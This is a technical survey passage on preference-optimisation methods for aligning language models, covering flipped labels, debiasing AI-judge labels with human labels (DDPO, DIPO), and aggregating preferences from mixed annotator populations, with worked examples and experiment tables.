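| Flipped labels | DPO, helpful–harmless | Sigmoid loss, helpful–harmless | DPO, UltraFeedback | Sigmoid loss, UltraFeedback |
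|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss was already ahead without added flips, so robustness to the added noise explains only part of its lead. *ROPO* repeats an earlier finding that ten percentage points more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30 per cent. Here, DPO lost only about five points when 40 per cent of the labels were flipped.

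### Flip rates that vary between examples

People are more likely to mislabel a pair when the two responses are similar or very long, so a single ε overcorrects the easy pairs and undercorrects the hard ones. With p = 0.8 and an assumed flip rate of 0.1, robust DPO fits 0.875 to a pair with no flips and 0.725 to a pair with a flip rate of 0.2.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each record x its own flip rate ε_x. Instead of correcting the label, they apply the flips to the policy's prediction. Writing q for the implied probability that the recorded winner wins, their loss is

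−log[(1 − ε_x)q + ε_x(1 − q)]

Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss with a constant ε and rejected it because its average does not equal DPO's clean loss. But for a pair with a known flip rate, the average is lowest when the flipped prediction equals p̃, which happens exactly when the unflipped prediction equals p. The loss therefore has the right minimiser despite being biased.

This loss also gives less weight to records that look mislabelled. Suppose ε_x = 0.1 and the policy gives the recorded winner only a 1 per cent chance. The gradient weight is 0.99 under DPO and 1.115 under robust DPO, but only 0.07 under this loss, because a flip is the more likely explanation. If ε_x exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign and training favours the recorded loser.

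The flip rate ε_x is hard to estimate. A label frequency of 0.74 is consistent with both p = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.1, and p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, separates the two by assuming that a logistic regression can predict the flip rate from a few features describing the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the current policy and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. The convergence proof for the regression assumes that the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly, and the consistency proof for the policy assumes that the flip rates are correct, so neither proof covers training that starts with both the policy and the flip rates wrong.

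To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped the records for which a randomly initialised model of this kind, adjusted to give the desired share of flips, predicted a flip probability of at least 0.8. With 40 per cent flipped, they measured accuracy on clean test pairs and the win rate against the starting model:

| Method | Pythia-1B, accuracy | Pythia-1B, win rate | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, win rate |
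|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 53.9% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 47.7% | 57.8% | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 68.5% |

These runs used UltraFeedback. The gaps were larger on a second dataset, a version of the helpful–harmless data with clearer differences between responses. Flipping 10 per cent of its labels in this way cut the smaller model's win rate under DPO from 87 to 34 per cent, while FA-DPO's stayed at 89. Flips that follow a pattern can evidently do far more damage than the same number of random ones, because the model learns the pattern.

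The test favours FA-DPO because the simulated flips came from the same kind of model that FA-DPO fits, although Xu and colleagues limited FA-DPO to the length features in these runs. Accuracy is a more dependable measure than win rate. On UltraFeedback, the smaller model's win rate under DPO rose from 56 to 65 per cent as flips increased from 20 to 30 per cent, which suggests large variation between training runs. Without added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2 to 73.1 per cent but left the win rate almost unchanged.

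Swapping the two responses doesn't change any of the features, so FA-DPO can learn that judges make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they systematically prefer the longer one.

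## DDPO and DIPO: correcting AI labels with human labels

Developers use language models as AI judges, a cheap substitute for human annotators, but these judges often systematically prefer longer responses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, given pairs of answers with equal content, chose the more elaborate one every time.

Let p_J(y≻y') be the probability that the AI judge picks y over y', and let Î be its label. DPO's decomposition works for any judge, so averaging the loss over AI labels gives KL(p_J‖q) + H(p_J). The sampled loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss under p_J, but the developer wants the loss under p, the probability that a human picks y.

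Suppose a policy has one adjustable preference for brevity, which sets the same margin for every news story. People choose the short summary for 80 per cent of stories. The AI judge agrees with them except on 10 per cent of stories, where people choose the short summary and it chooses the long one, so its labels favour the short summary 70 per cent of the time. With N AI labels, the expected squared error of the fitted probability is

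0.1² + 0.21/N

With n human labels, it is 0.16/n. More AI labels shrink only the second term of the first expression, so even an unlimited number of them would only match sixteen human labels.

AI labels alone cannot reveal this bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues consider a judge whose log-odds equal the difference in quality between two answers plus c times the difference in elaboration. If one adds δ to the quality score of every elaborate answer and subtracts δ from c, every predicted probability stays the same. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every value of c fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Separating quality from bias requires outside information, such as trusted labels or the same content written at two lengths. Of the fifteen judges they tested, the cheap ones tended to favour elaborate answers strongly, while the frontier models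 did not.

### What Debiased DPO subtracts

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of human labels to measure the judge's effect on the loss. Their method, Debiased DPO (DDPO), needs N pairs with AI labels and n pairs with both kinds of label. Its loss is A − (B − C), where

- A is the average DPO loss on the N AI labels;
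- B is the weighted average loss on the AI labels for the n human-labelled pairs;
- C is the weighted average loss on the human labels for those same n pairs.

With the right weights, A and B both average to the judge's loss, so they cancel in expectation. That leaves C, whose average is the human loss. This holds no matter how the judge errs.

The correction has a simple form. With z = τh(y,y'), DPO's loss on a label I is log(1 + e^z) − Iz, so

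C − B = −(weighted average of (I − Î)z)

Pairs on which the person and the AI judge agree contribute nothing to the correction. Each disagreement adds a linear term that pushes the margin towards the human choice.

For the brevity example, suppose the judge chooses the short summary in 7,000 of 10,000 AI-labelled pairs. Another 100 pairs have both labels. People choose the short summary in 77 of them and the judge in 68. With all weights equal to 1, the DDPO loss is lowest at a probability of 0.70 + (0.77 − 0.68) = 0.79:

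| Labels used | Fitted probability | Best τh |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Human only | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| DDPO | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| Unlimited human labels | 0.80 | 1.39 |

DDPO does better than the human labels alone here because the 100 pairs happened to include too few stories that suit a short summary. The judge's share on those pairs was also low, at 0.68 instead of 0.70, which shows part of the sampling error.

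As with robust DPO, these straight lines mean the loss has no lower bound if a model can memorise individual pairs. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) develops almost the same loss for image generators, but omits the weights and includes the human-labelled pairs in the first average. The paper shows that using this loss is equivalent to replacing the labels. When a quarter of the pairs have human labels and the human and AI labels for a pair disagree, the target becomes 4 or −3 instead of 1 or 0.

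### The density-ratio weights

B cancels A only if both averages describe the same kind of pair. Human-labelled pairs may come from an older dataset whose responses another model wrote. DDPO therefore multiplies each human-labelled pair by

w = [π_AI(y)/π_H(y)] × [π_AI(y')/π_H(y')]

where π_AI and π_H are the policies that generated the AI-labelled and human-labelled responses.

Suppose half of the responses in the AI-labelled pairs are long, but only a fifth of those in the human-labelled pairs. Pairs of one short and one long response then make up 50 per cent of the AI-labelled set and 32 per cent of the human-labelled set. Each such human-labelled pair gets a weight of (0.5/0.8) × (0.5/0.2) = 1.56, which raises their share to 50 per cent. Without weights, the correction would remove only 64 per cent of the judge's bias, and the fitted probability would average 0.764 instead of 0.80.

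For real text, the weight is the product of the ratios for every token in both responses. Suppose each response has 100 tokens. If the average log-probability per token is 0.1 higher under π_AI than under π_H, the weight is e^20, or almost 500 million. Xia and colleagues assume in their theory that the weights are bounded. If π_H is unknown, the developer must also estimate it.

### When the correction adds noise

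An unbiased correction can be worse than discarding the AI labels. The noise in DDPO's fitted probability comes mainly from the n differences I − Î, which can vary more than the human labels themselves. The table compares three judges in the brevity example, assuming unlimited AI labels. Each figure is a variance that one divides by n:

| AI judge | Disagreement with people | Human labels only | DDPO | Best λ |
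|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild bias (chooses short 70% of the time) | 10% | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| Strong bias (chooses short 40% of the time) | 40% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.133 |
| Copies the human label, then flips 40% at random | 40% | 0.160 | 0.342 | 0.156 |

The last column comes from prediction-powered inference, the statistical method DDPO builds on. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write its general form as C + λ(A − B). Since A − B averages to zero, any λ gives an unbiased loss. DDPO uses λ = 1, while λ = 0 ignores the AI labels. The best λ is lower for less informative judges, and is 0.67, 0.33 and 0.13 for the three judges above.

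At the start of training, every implied probability is 1/2, so each human label contributes a gradient of size 1/2 in ordinary DPO. DDPO's correction contributes 1 when the person and the judge disagree and 0 when they agree. The mean squared contribution is therefore 1/4 for DPO and equal to the disagreement rate for DDPO's correction. As a rough rule, if the person and the judge disagree on more than about a quarter of pairs, DDPO's gradient is likely to be noisier at this stage than that of ordinary DPO on the human labels.

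Even the best λ leaves a variance proportional to 1/n, which more AI labels cannot reduce. Frankel and colleagues reduce the variance further by applying only part of the correction, which introduces some bias. Their method estimates the best share to apply during training. With five human labels and the mildly biased judge, the best share is 43 per cent, and the expected squared error is 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best unbiased version and 0.010 for AI labels alone. With 100 human labels, the best share is 94 per cent and the advantage almost disappears.

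The regret bound that Xia and colleagues prove for DDPO does not contradict these figures. It limits the loss of expected reward, under Bradley–Terry, to the order of

(1/τ) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights) ]

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and ν is the rate of disagreement between human and AI labels. The bound also grows when the policies barely overlap. A lower ν reduces the need for human labels, but an upper bound with unspecified constants cannot show that DDPO beats human labels alone. Nor does ν reach zero for a perfect judge that samples its verdicts. If p = 0.8 for a pair, two independent draws disagree 32 per cent of the time.

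### Debiased IPO

Xia and colleagues also propose Debiased IPO (DIPO), which avoids Bradley–Terry by returning to IPO's objective, with π_ref as the opponent. Instead of a regression on stored pairs, it uses a direct estimate of the win rate. At every step, the current policy π writes a response to each prompt, the reference policy writes two, and the AI judge compares the new response with both. The average result estimates the judge's win rate for π, so DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias:

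average over human-labelled pairs of ½(Î − I)[v(y,y') − v(y',y)]

v(y,y') = π(y)π_ref(y') / [π_H(y)π_H(y')]

Weighting by the ratio v makes pairs from π_H representative of pairs whose first response comes from π and second from π_ref. The weighted average of Î − I is then the win rate under the judge's labels minus the win rate under human labels. The second term uses the same pair in the opposite order.

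In the brevity example, let π_ref and π_H write the short summary half the time and π 90 per cent of the time. The human win rate of π is 0.62, but the judge's win rate for π is 0.58. For a pair of one short and one long summary, v is 1.8 when the short summary comes first and 0.2 when the long one does, so half the difference is 0.8. Such pairs make up half of the data, and Î − I averages −0.1 when the short summary comes first. The estimated bias is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.04, and subtracting it from 0.58 gives the human win rate of 0.62.

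Unlike DDPO's weights, DIPO's change with the policy during training. Suppose a response makes up one in a thousand human-labelled responses and training raises its probability under π to one half. If π_ref equals π_H, its weight rises from 1 to 500, so one human label can dominate the estimate. DIPO clips the weights to prevent this, but clipping adds bias. With a cap of 10, the correction removes only 2 per cent of the judge's bias on that response. Clipping therefore does the most harm where the policy has moved furthest from the human data, and the policy may have moved there because the judge overrates those responses.

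IPO's regression loss could also be corrected with fixed weights. The difference between (h − Î/τ)² and (h − I/τ)² is 2h(I − Î)/τ plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Subtracting the weighted average of this difference over the human-labelled pairs would restore the human loss, as in DDPO. Proposition 3 would then apply, provided the AI-labelled pairs are independent draws from μ. Xia and colleagues did not test this version.

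### What "doubly robust" protects against

DIPO relies on two models that could be wrong, the judge's preference probabilities and the estimate of π_H in the weights. It is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the truth when either model is correct. An accurate judge leaves no bias to remove, so DIPO still converges if the weights are wrong. If the weights are accurate, the human labels remove the judge's bias, however large it is.

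When the judge's probabilities and the weights are both slightly wrong, the remaining bias is roughly the product of the two errors. If the judge's probability is off by 0.1 and the weights are 20 per cent too small, the correction removes 0.08 of the error and leaves 0.02. The last term of DDPO's bound contains a similar product.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this property in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method, DRPO, combines a preference model with weighted human labels but needs no large AI-labelled dataset. They estimated a film-review model's win rate, whose true value was 0.681, and repeated the test 500 times. They used random numbers as the wrong preference model and a model without fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. The error stayed high only when both were wrong.

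Among models trained on Reddit summaries, GPT-4o chose DRPO's output over robust DPO's 65 per cent of the time and over IPO's 98.5 per cent of the time. IPO's settings may partly explain the second figure, since its results depend strongly on τ. After training on Anthropic's dialogues, DRPO did about as well on general instructions as the DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

For DIPO, Xia and colleagues prove a further result about efficiency. With many more AI comparisons than human labels, its estimate of the win rate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator can have without a parametric model of preferences. The conditions are demanding:

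- the judge's probabilities approach the human ones as the data grow;
- the estimate of π_H approaches the truth;
- the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n;
- the human data cover everything that π and π_ref produce;
- the judge supplies probabilities, or enough repeated verdicts to approximate them.

The first condition excludes a judge with a permanent bias, the problem that motivates the method. With such a judge, accurate weights still make the estimate converge to the human win rate, but the theorem no longer shows that its variance is the lowest possible. The proof also assumes that the clipping limits are wide enough that they never take effect.

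### The DDPO experiments

Most of the "AI labels" in the DDPO experiments were simulated rather than produced by an AI judge. Xia and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in each dataset at random, then restored the true labels for a random 20 per cent of pairs. The main baseline was DPO trained on this mixture, in which roughly a third of the labels were wrong.

The sentiment test used GPT-Neo-125M, trained on IMDb film reviews, with GPT-4o-mini's choices as the true labels. The summary and dialogue tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on datasets with real human labels. A second dialogue test used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the AI labels and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in place of human labellers. The two models agreed on 62 per cent of pairs.

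| Task and sampling temperature | Starting model | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, 1.0 | 30.2% | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, 0.7 | 49.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Dialogue with AI judge, 0.1 | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
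| Dialogue with AI judge, 0.7 | 50.7% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

The sentiment figures are win rates against the starting model. According to the table captions, the others are win rates against responses in the dataset. The paper's text says these are also against the starting model, but the starting model would then score about 50 per cent in every row.

DDPO clearly beats naive mixing, but the experiments do not compare it with DPO trained only on the 20 per cent of pairs with true labels. Random flips at this rate make AI labels almost useless, as the variance table showed, so the true labels may account for most of DDPO's success. Its two wins over DPO with all true labels also suggest that a fifth of the labels is nearly enough for these tasks. The human-labelled pairs were a random sample from the same pool, so the correct weights were all 1 and the experiments did not test the weighting.

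Pham and colleagues did include a human-only baseline. They trained two image generators on 5,000 pairs, with human labels for 1,250 and labels from an AI judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the rest. The scores come from PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference:

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
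| 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

This judge agreed with people on about 80 per cent of pairs. The researchers also tried CLIP, an image-and-text model that agreed with people only about half the time. With CLIP's labels, DeDPO scored 22.57 on SDXL, the same as with human labels alone. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 21.90, an improvement over human labels alone, so the gain on that model seems not to depend on an informative judge. Raising the number of AI labels from about 3,000 to 98,000 barely changed DeDPO's score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, as one would expect if the human labels set the limit.

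Frankel and colleagues also made a comparison with human labels alone. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback, keeping the original labels for 5 per cent of the pairs and flipping the labels of 10 per cent of the rest. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 64 per cent with only the original labels, 67 with naive mixing, 69 with an unbiased correction that tunes λ, and 72 with ABC-Align.

### The DIPO experiments

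The DIPO tests used the same three tasks but trained for one pass, because generating responses during training is slow. The naive baseline optimises the win rate on mixed labels without correction. "Sampled IPO" is the regression loss on stored pairs. DIPO+ adds a second win-rate estimate from human labels alone.

| Task and temperature | Naive | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
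| Sentiment | 79.9% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 66.2% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Summaries, 1.0 | 54.7% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 68.1% | 83.9% |
| Dialogue, 0.7 | 57.4% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Summaries with AI judge, 0.1 | 77.6% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Summaries with AI judge, 1.0 | 65.5% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 73.1% | 82.7% |

Language models supplied the "human" labels throughout. DIPO did better than the naive baseline every time but worse than Sampled IPO in four of these six rows. Random flips are an easy case for the regression loss because they only weaken its targets uniformly. Xia and colleagues also print the loss with a winner's target of 1/τ instead of 1/(2τ), which offsets part of that weakening. In the last two rows, the labels come from two language models that agreed on 78 per cent of pairs, and DIPO and Sampled IPO each did better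 in one row.

DIPO+ adds two estimates of the same win rate, so their sum is about twice that rate. Unless the divergence penalty also doubles, this halves the effective regularisation, which may explain some of DIPO+'s gain.

### Different prompts and faulty human labels

The density-ratio weights correct for different responses to the same prompts, but not for different prompts. Suppose the AI labels cover news stories and forum posts equally, while the human labels cover only news. If the AI judge is accurate on news but favours long summaries of forum posts, the judge and the human labellers never disagree in the human data, so the correction is zero and the bias stays. Weighting by the ratio of prompt frequencies can solve the problem when the human data include some forum posts, but no weighting can when they include none.

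The same problem arises when a developer sends people only the pairs on which the judge seems unsure. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that combines AI predictions with human feedback assumes that earlier verdicts do not influence which items people label. A developer who selects pairs based on the judge's uncertainty has to give every pair a known chance of selection and divide its weight by that chance.

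*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead recalibrates the AI judge before training, so that its errors nearly average out within groups, such as answers from the judge's own model family. Because DPO's loss is linear in the label, errors that average to zero within a group do not affect the gradient of a margin that the whole group shares.

All these methods assume that the human labels are correct on average. If 10 per cent of those labels are flipped at random, DDPO removes the judge's bias but converges to 0.74 instead of 0.80. When the flip rate is known, replacing I in the correction with robust DPO's corrected label restores the target but increases the variance. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human preference labels as a noisy target because they carry the annotators' biases. Biases that annotators share with the AI judge are harder to remove than random flips. If both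 favour long answers for the wrong reasons, their labels agree on those pairs and the correction there is zero.

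## Mixed populations: what anonymous labels cannot reveal

Suppose every label comes from a person, nobody makes mistakes, and the dataset records each verdict correctly. The labels then average to p(y≻y'), the population's preference probability, and the equalities for IPO and DPO hold. But a developer may want the policy with the highest average reward across people, and even unlimited correct labels may not be enough to find it.

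### Strong preferences against weak ones

Take two responses, A and B. In the population, 30 per cent of judges value A over B by 4 reward units and 70 per cent value B over A by 1. Each judge follows Bradley–Terry, so a member of the minority picks A with probability σ(4) = 0.982 and a member of the majority picks it with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. Then

average reward of A minus that of B = 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5

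expected label I(A,B) = 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483

A has the higher average reward, but the expected label favours B. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, maximising the average reward gives A a probability of 0.993. With unlimited labels, DPO gives A a probability of about one third and IPO gives it 0.46.

Even if the minority preferred A by 400 units instead of 4, the labels would still favour the other response. The expected label would rise only to 0.488, because the minority already pick A almost every time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar 70–30 population to make this point. It also proves that, when a person's reward is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the logistic loss recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is proportional to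 the variance of their labels, so people who choose more consistently count for less.

### A second population with the same labels

A population of identical judges who each assign B a reward 0.069 higher than A's would also pick A with probability 0.483. If each person gives one anonymous label, the labels from both populations are independent and equally likely to favour A, so any training method has the same chance of producing any given policy from either population. Yet the average reward favours A in the first population and B in the second.

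Reweighting the records does not help. A weight can depend only on the pair and the label, and these have the same joint distribution in both populations.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result for any continuous preference model with at least two responses and two types of people. One proof dilutes the population with indifferent people and scales up everyone else's rewards to keep the averages the same. For example, if 99 per cent of people are indifferent and the rest have their rewards multiplied by 100, the average difference between A and B is still 0.5, but the expected label is now 0.498. With further dilution, the labels approach fair coin tosses whatever the average reward was, so no fixed amount of data guarantees a better ranking than guessing.

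Aouad and colleagues show that such cases cannot arise if individual reward differences are spread symmetrically around their mean, because the majority then always prefers the response with the higher average reward. Their sign estimator therefore uses only which response the majority prefers and ignores the size of the majority. In a simulation with artificial personas based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, although the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. The population in the example is strongly skewed, so the sign estimator would choose B, as DPO does.

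### Why average reward, and what DPO learns instead

Shirali and colleagues give a reason for targeting average reward. Adding a constant to one type's rewards changes no labels, but it could change the ranking of responses if the target were the reward of the worst-off type. Under weak regularity conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem, and weighting each person equally gives the average.

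DPO still ranks responses by their win rates against the responses in the data. Shirali and colleagues identify this ranking with the Borda count from voting theory. Labels from a mixture of Bradley–Terry judges generally do not fit a single Bradley–Terry model, so the ranking can depend on which pairs the developer collects.

In one of their examples, there are two equally common types. One gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. DPO also ranks it above the first when the third makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses. At 4 per cent, DPO ranks the first above the second, although neither type likes the third response best.

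### Two labels from the same person

Knowing that two labels came from the same person is enough to distinguish the populations in the A–B example. If each person judges the pair twice, independently, the chance that they pick A both times is 0.340 in the mixed population and 0.233 among identical judges.

Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to correct DPO. They train a second model to predict how often one person gives both of two verdicts, then use it to estimate V, the variance of reward differences across people. If d is the average reward difference, the expected label is approximately

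σ(d) + ½ σ''(d) V

where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The corrected method fits the whole expression to the labels, with the policy's scaled margin in place of d.

In the A–B example, the true values are d = 0.5 and V = 5.25. The first term alone is 0.622, while the full expression gives 0.471, much closer to the true 0.483. The weak point is the estimate of V, which assumes that people's reward differences lie close to their mean. Even with perfect data and the correct d, the estimate here is 1.93, so the predicted label is 0.567.

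This error is large enough to make the correction fail. Starting from the reference policy, training on this pair would end at a scaled margin of −0.12, slightly further from 0.5 than DPO's −0.07. If the correction were multiplied by more than about 2.3, training would at first move towards A. Shirali and colleagues also found that multipliers larger than the theoretical value of 1 worked better in their simulation.

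### One label from every type

With more information about the annotators, a loss can recover the average reward exactly. Shirali and colleagues assume that

- there are finitely many types, all equally common;
- each type follows Bradley–Terry;
- every pair has one label from each type.

Their loss keeps only unanimous records. If there are N types and type i values A over B by dᵢ, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are

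exp(d₁ + … + d_N) = exp(N × average difference)

If we multiply the scaled margin in DPO's loss by N and train on these records, the policy therefore approaches the one that maximises average reward as the amount of data grows.

The loss can require a very large number of labels. Representing the 30–70 population with equally common types takes ten types, three that prefer A by 4 and seven that prefer B by 1. A unanimous verdict favours A with odds of e⁵, and the loss recovers the correct difference of 0.5. But only about one record in 10,000 is unanimous, so each usable record requires roughly 100,000 labels. The loss wastes fewer labels when there are fewer types. In another of their examples, one type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. About 9 per cent of the comparisons between short and medium summaries would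 be unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can use the split votes if it depends on the prompt and responses only through π and π_ref. This follows from how often each pattern of votes occurs. A pattern's frequency relative to a unanimous vote for B is exp(the sum of dᵢ over the types that chose A). At the correct policy, the derivatives of the loss, weighted by these relative frequencies, must cancel for every population with the same average difference. For unanimous votes, the relative frequencies depend only on that average. Each split pattern's relative frequency varies differently from the others as the individual dᵢ change, so the other terms cannot cancel its contribution and its derivative must be zero. The theorem is stated for more than three types, but this argument also covers two and three.

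The restriction applies to losses that train the policy directly. A developer who knows each annotator's type can fit a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, and relabel the pairs before running DPO. This method uses every label but requires training and storing several models.

### The experiments on mixed preferences

Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different political groups from Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the answer with the highest win rate was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking by win rate for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23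 per cent of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These results show that the problem can arise with realistic opinions, but the rewards came from a model of survey answers, not from people comparing responses.

In a simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle, each of three types preferred a different position. The average reward was highest near the two outer positions, but DPO favoured the middle one. Corrected DPO favoured the outer positions, and training with the loss based on unanimous records produced a policy close to the optimal one.

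The language-model experiment used Llama-3-8B and Anthropic's helpful–harmless dialogues, relabelled by three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The scores show how often the trained model agreed with the average reward on test pairs:

| Labels | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One from a random, anonymous type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous verdict of all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

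The unanimous dataset lost no pairs because the researchers redrew each pair's three simulated verdicts until all three agreed. Each pair therefore needed at least three labels instead of one. The gain of 4.3 percentage points shows that unanimous labels are more informative, but it does not show that collecting them is the best use of a fixed labelling budget.

### The case for win rates

Win rates and Nash policies are defined by the population's preference probability, so anonymous labels are sufficient. In the A–B example, a random judge prefers B 51.7 per cent of the time, so a method that favours B is correct by that standard.

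Average reward is also a contestable target, because adding reward units across people assumes that how consistently a person chooses measures how much they care. A difference of four units means only that a person picks A about 98 times in 100, which could reflect a lot at stake or a slight difference that they notice every time. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that some objectives may have to be defined through choice probabilities because no reward function exists.

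Nash policies also offer some protection to average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the probability of choosing y over y' is σ(β[u(y) − u(y')]). A larger β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. For a Nash policy restricted to a fixed maximum divergence from π_ref, they prove that distortion is at most

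(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

On this scale, with β = 4 and a utility of 0 for each person's less preferred response, the minority's utility for A in the A–B example is 1 and the majority's utility for B is 0.25. The average utilities are 0.30 for A and 0.175 for B. Without regularisation, the Nash policy always produces B, so its distortion is 1.71, below the bound of 2.07.

With one label per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this bound. The proof uses a small minority that strongly prefers one response and a majority that slightly prefers all the others. The two groups are balanced so that every label is equally likely to favour either response in the pair, which means the labels give no information about which response the minority prefers.

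Gölz and colleagues obtain weaker guarantees for RLHF, and for DPO, which is equivalent in their setting. Without a limit on divergence, the worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in β if the compared responses come from a distribution very different from π_ref. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Its distortion grows only in proportion to β when the compared responses come from π_ref, and a mismatch causes moderate losses unless it is extreme. Much of the danger therefore comes from how the pairs are chosen, not from disagreement alone.

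### Guarantees for groups

If a developer knows something about each user, the model can give different users different responses. In the A–B example, giving each type its favourite raises average utility to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, compared with 0.30 for the best single response.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) aim for part of this gain using one comparison per person. Their method, GLHF (groupwise learning from human feedback), requires each person's membership in predefined groups, which may overlap, both in training and in use. It is designed to find a policy that no fixed distribution of responses would beat by much in any group's comparisons.

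GLHF computes an unbiased estimate from each sampled comparison. Suppose the current policy gives the winner probability π(a) and the loser probability π(b), and the pair was selected with probability ρ. GLHF adds π(b)/ρ to the winner's score and subtracts π(a)/ρ from the loser's. On average, each response's score equals its probability of beating the current policy minus its probability of losing to it. Dividing by ρ lets the developer choose which pairs to compare without changing the target. Each comparison updates a separate policy for every group that the person who made it belongs to, and the model serves a weighted mixture of these policies.

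With T comparisons, m possible responses and a group that makes up a share s of the population, the guaranteed error shrinks as √(m/(Ts)), ignoring logarithmic factors and the divergence limit. This rate requires choosing one response in each pair from the current policy. With uniformly chosen pairs, m² replaces m. The error grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups require many comparisons. With four responses, six groups and a divergence limit of 0.5, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence for a group with a fifth of the population takes about a million comparisons. An error of 0.1 means no alternative wins more than 55 per cent of the group's comparisons.

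Even with unlimited data, the guarantee for average utility is Gölz and colleagues' bound, applied separately to each group. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on this guarantee in the worst case. When members of a group share a favourite response and the divergence limit allows the model to produce it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the second set while playing sixteen personas. The researchers simulated one comparison per respondent and measured distortion in the worst-served group:

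| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, whole population as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| One Nash policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

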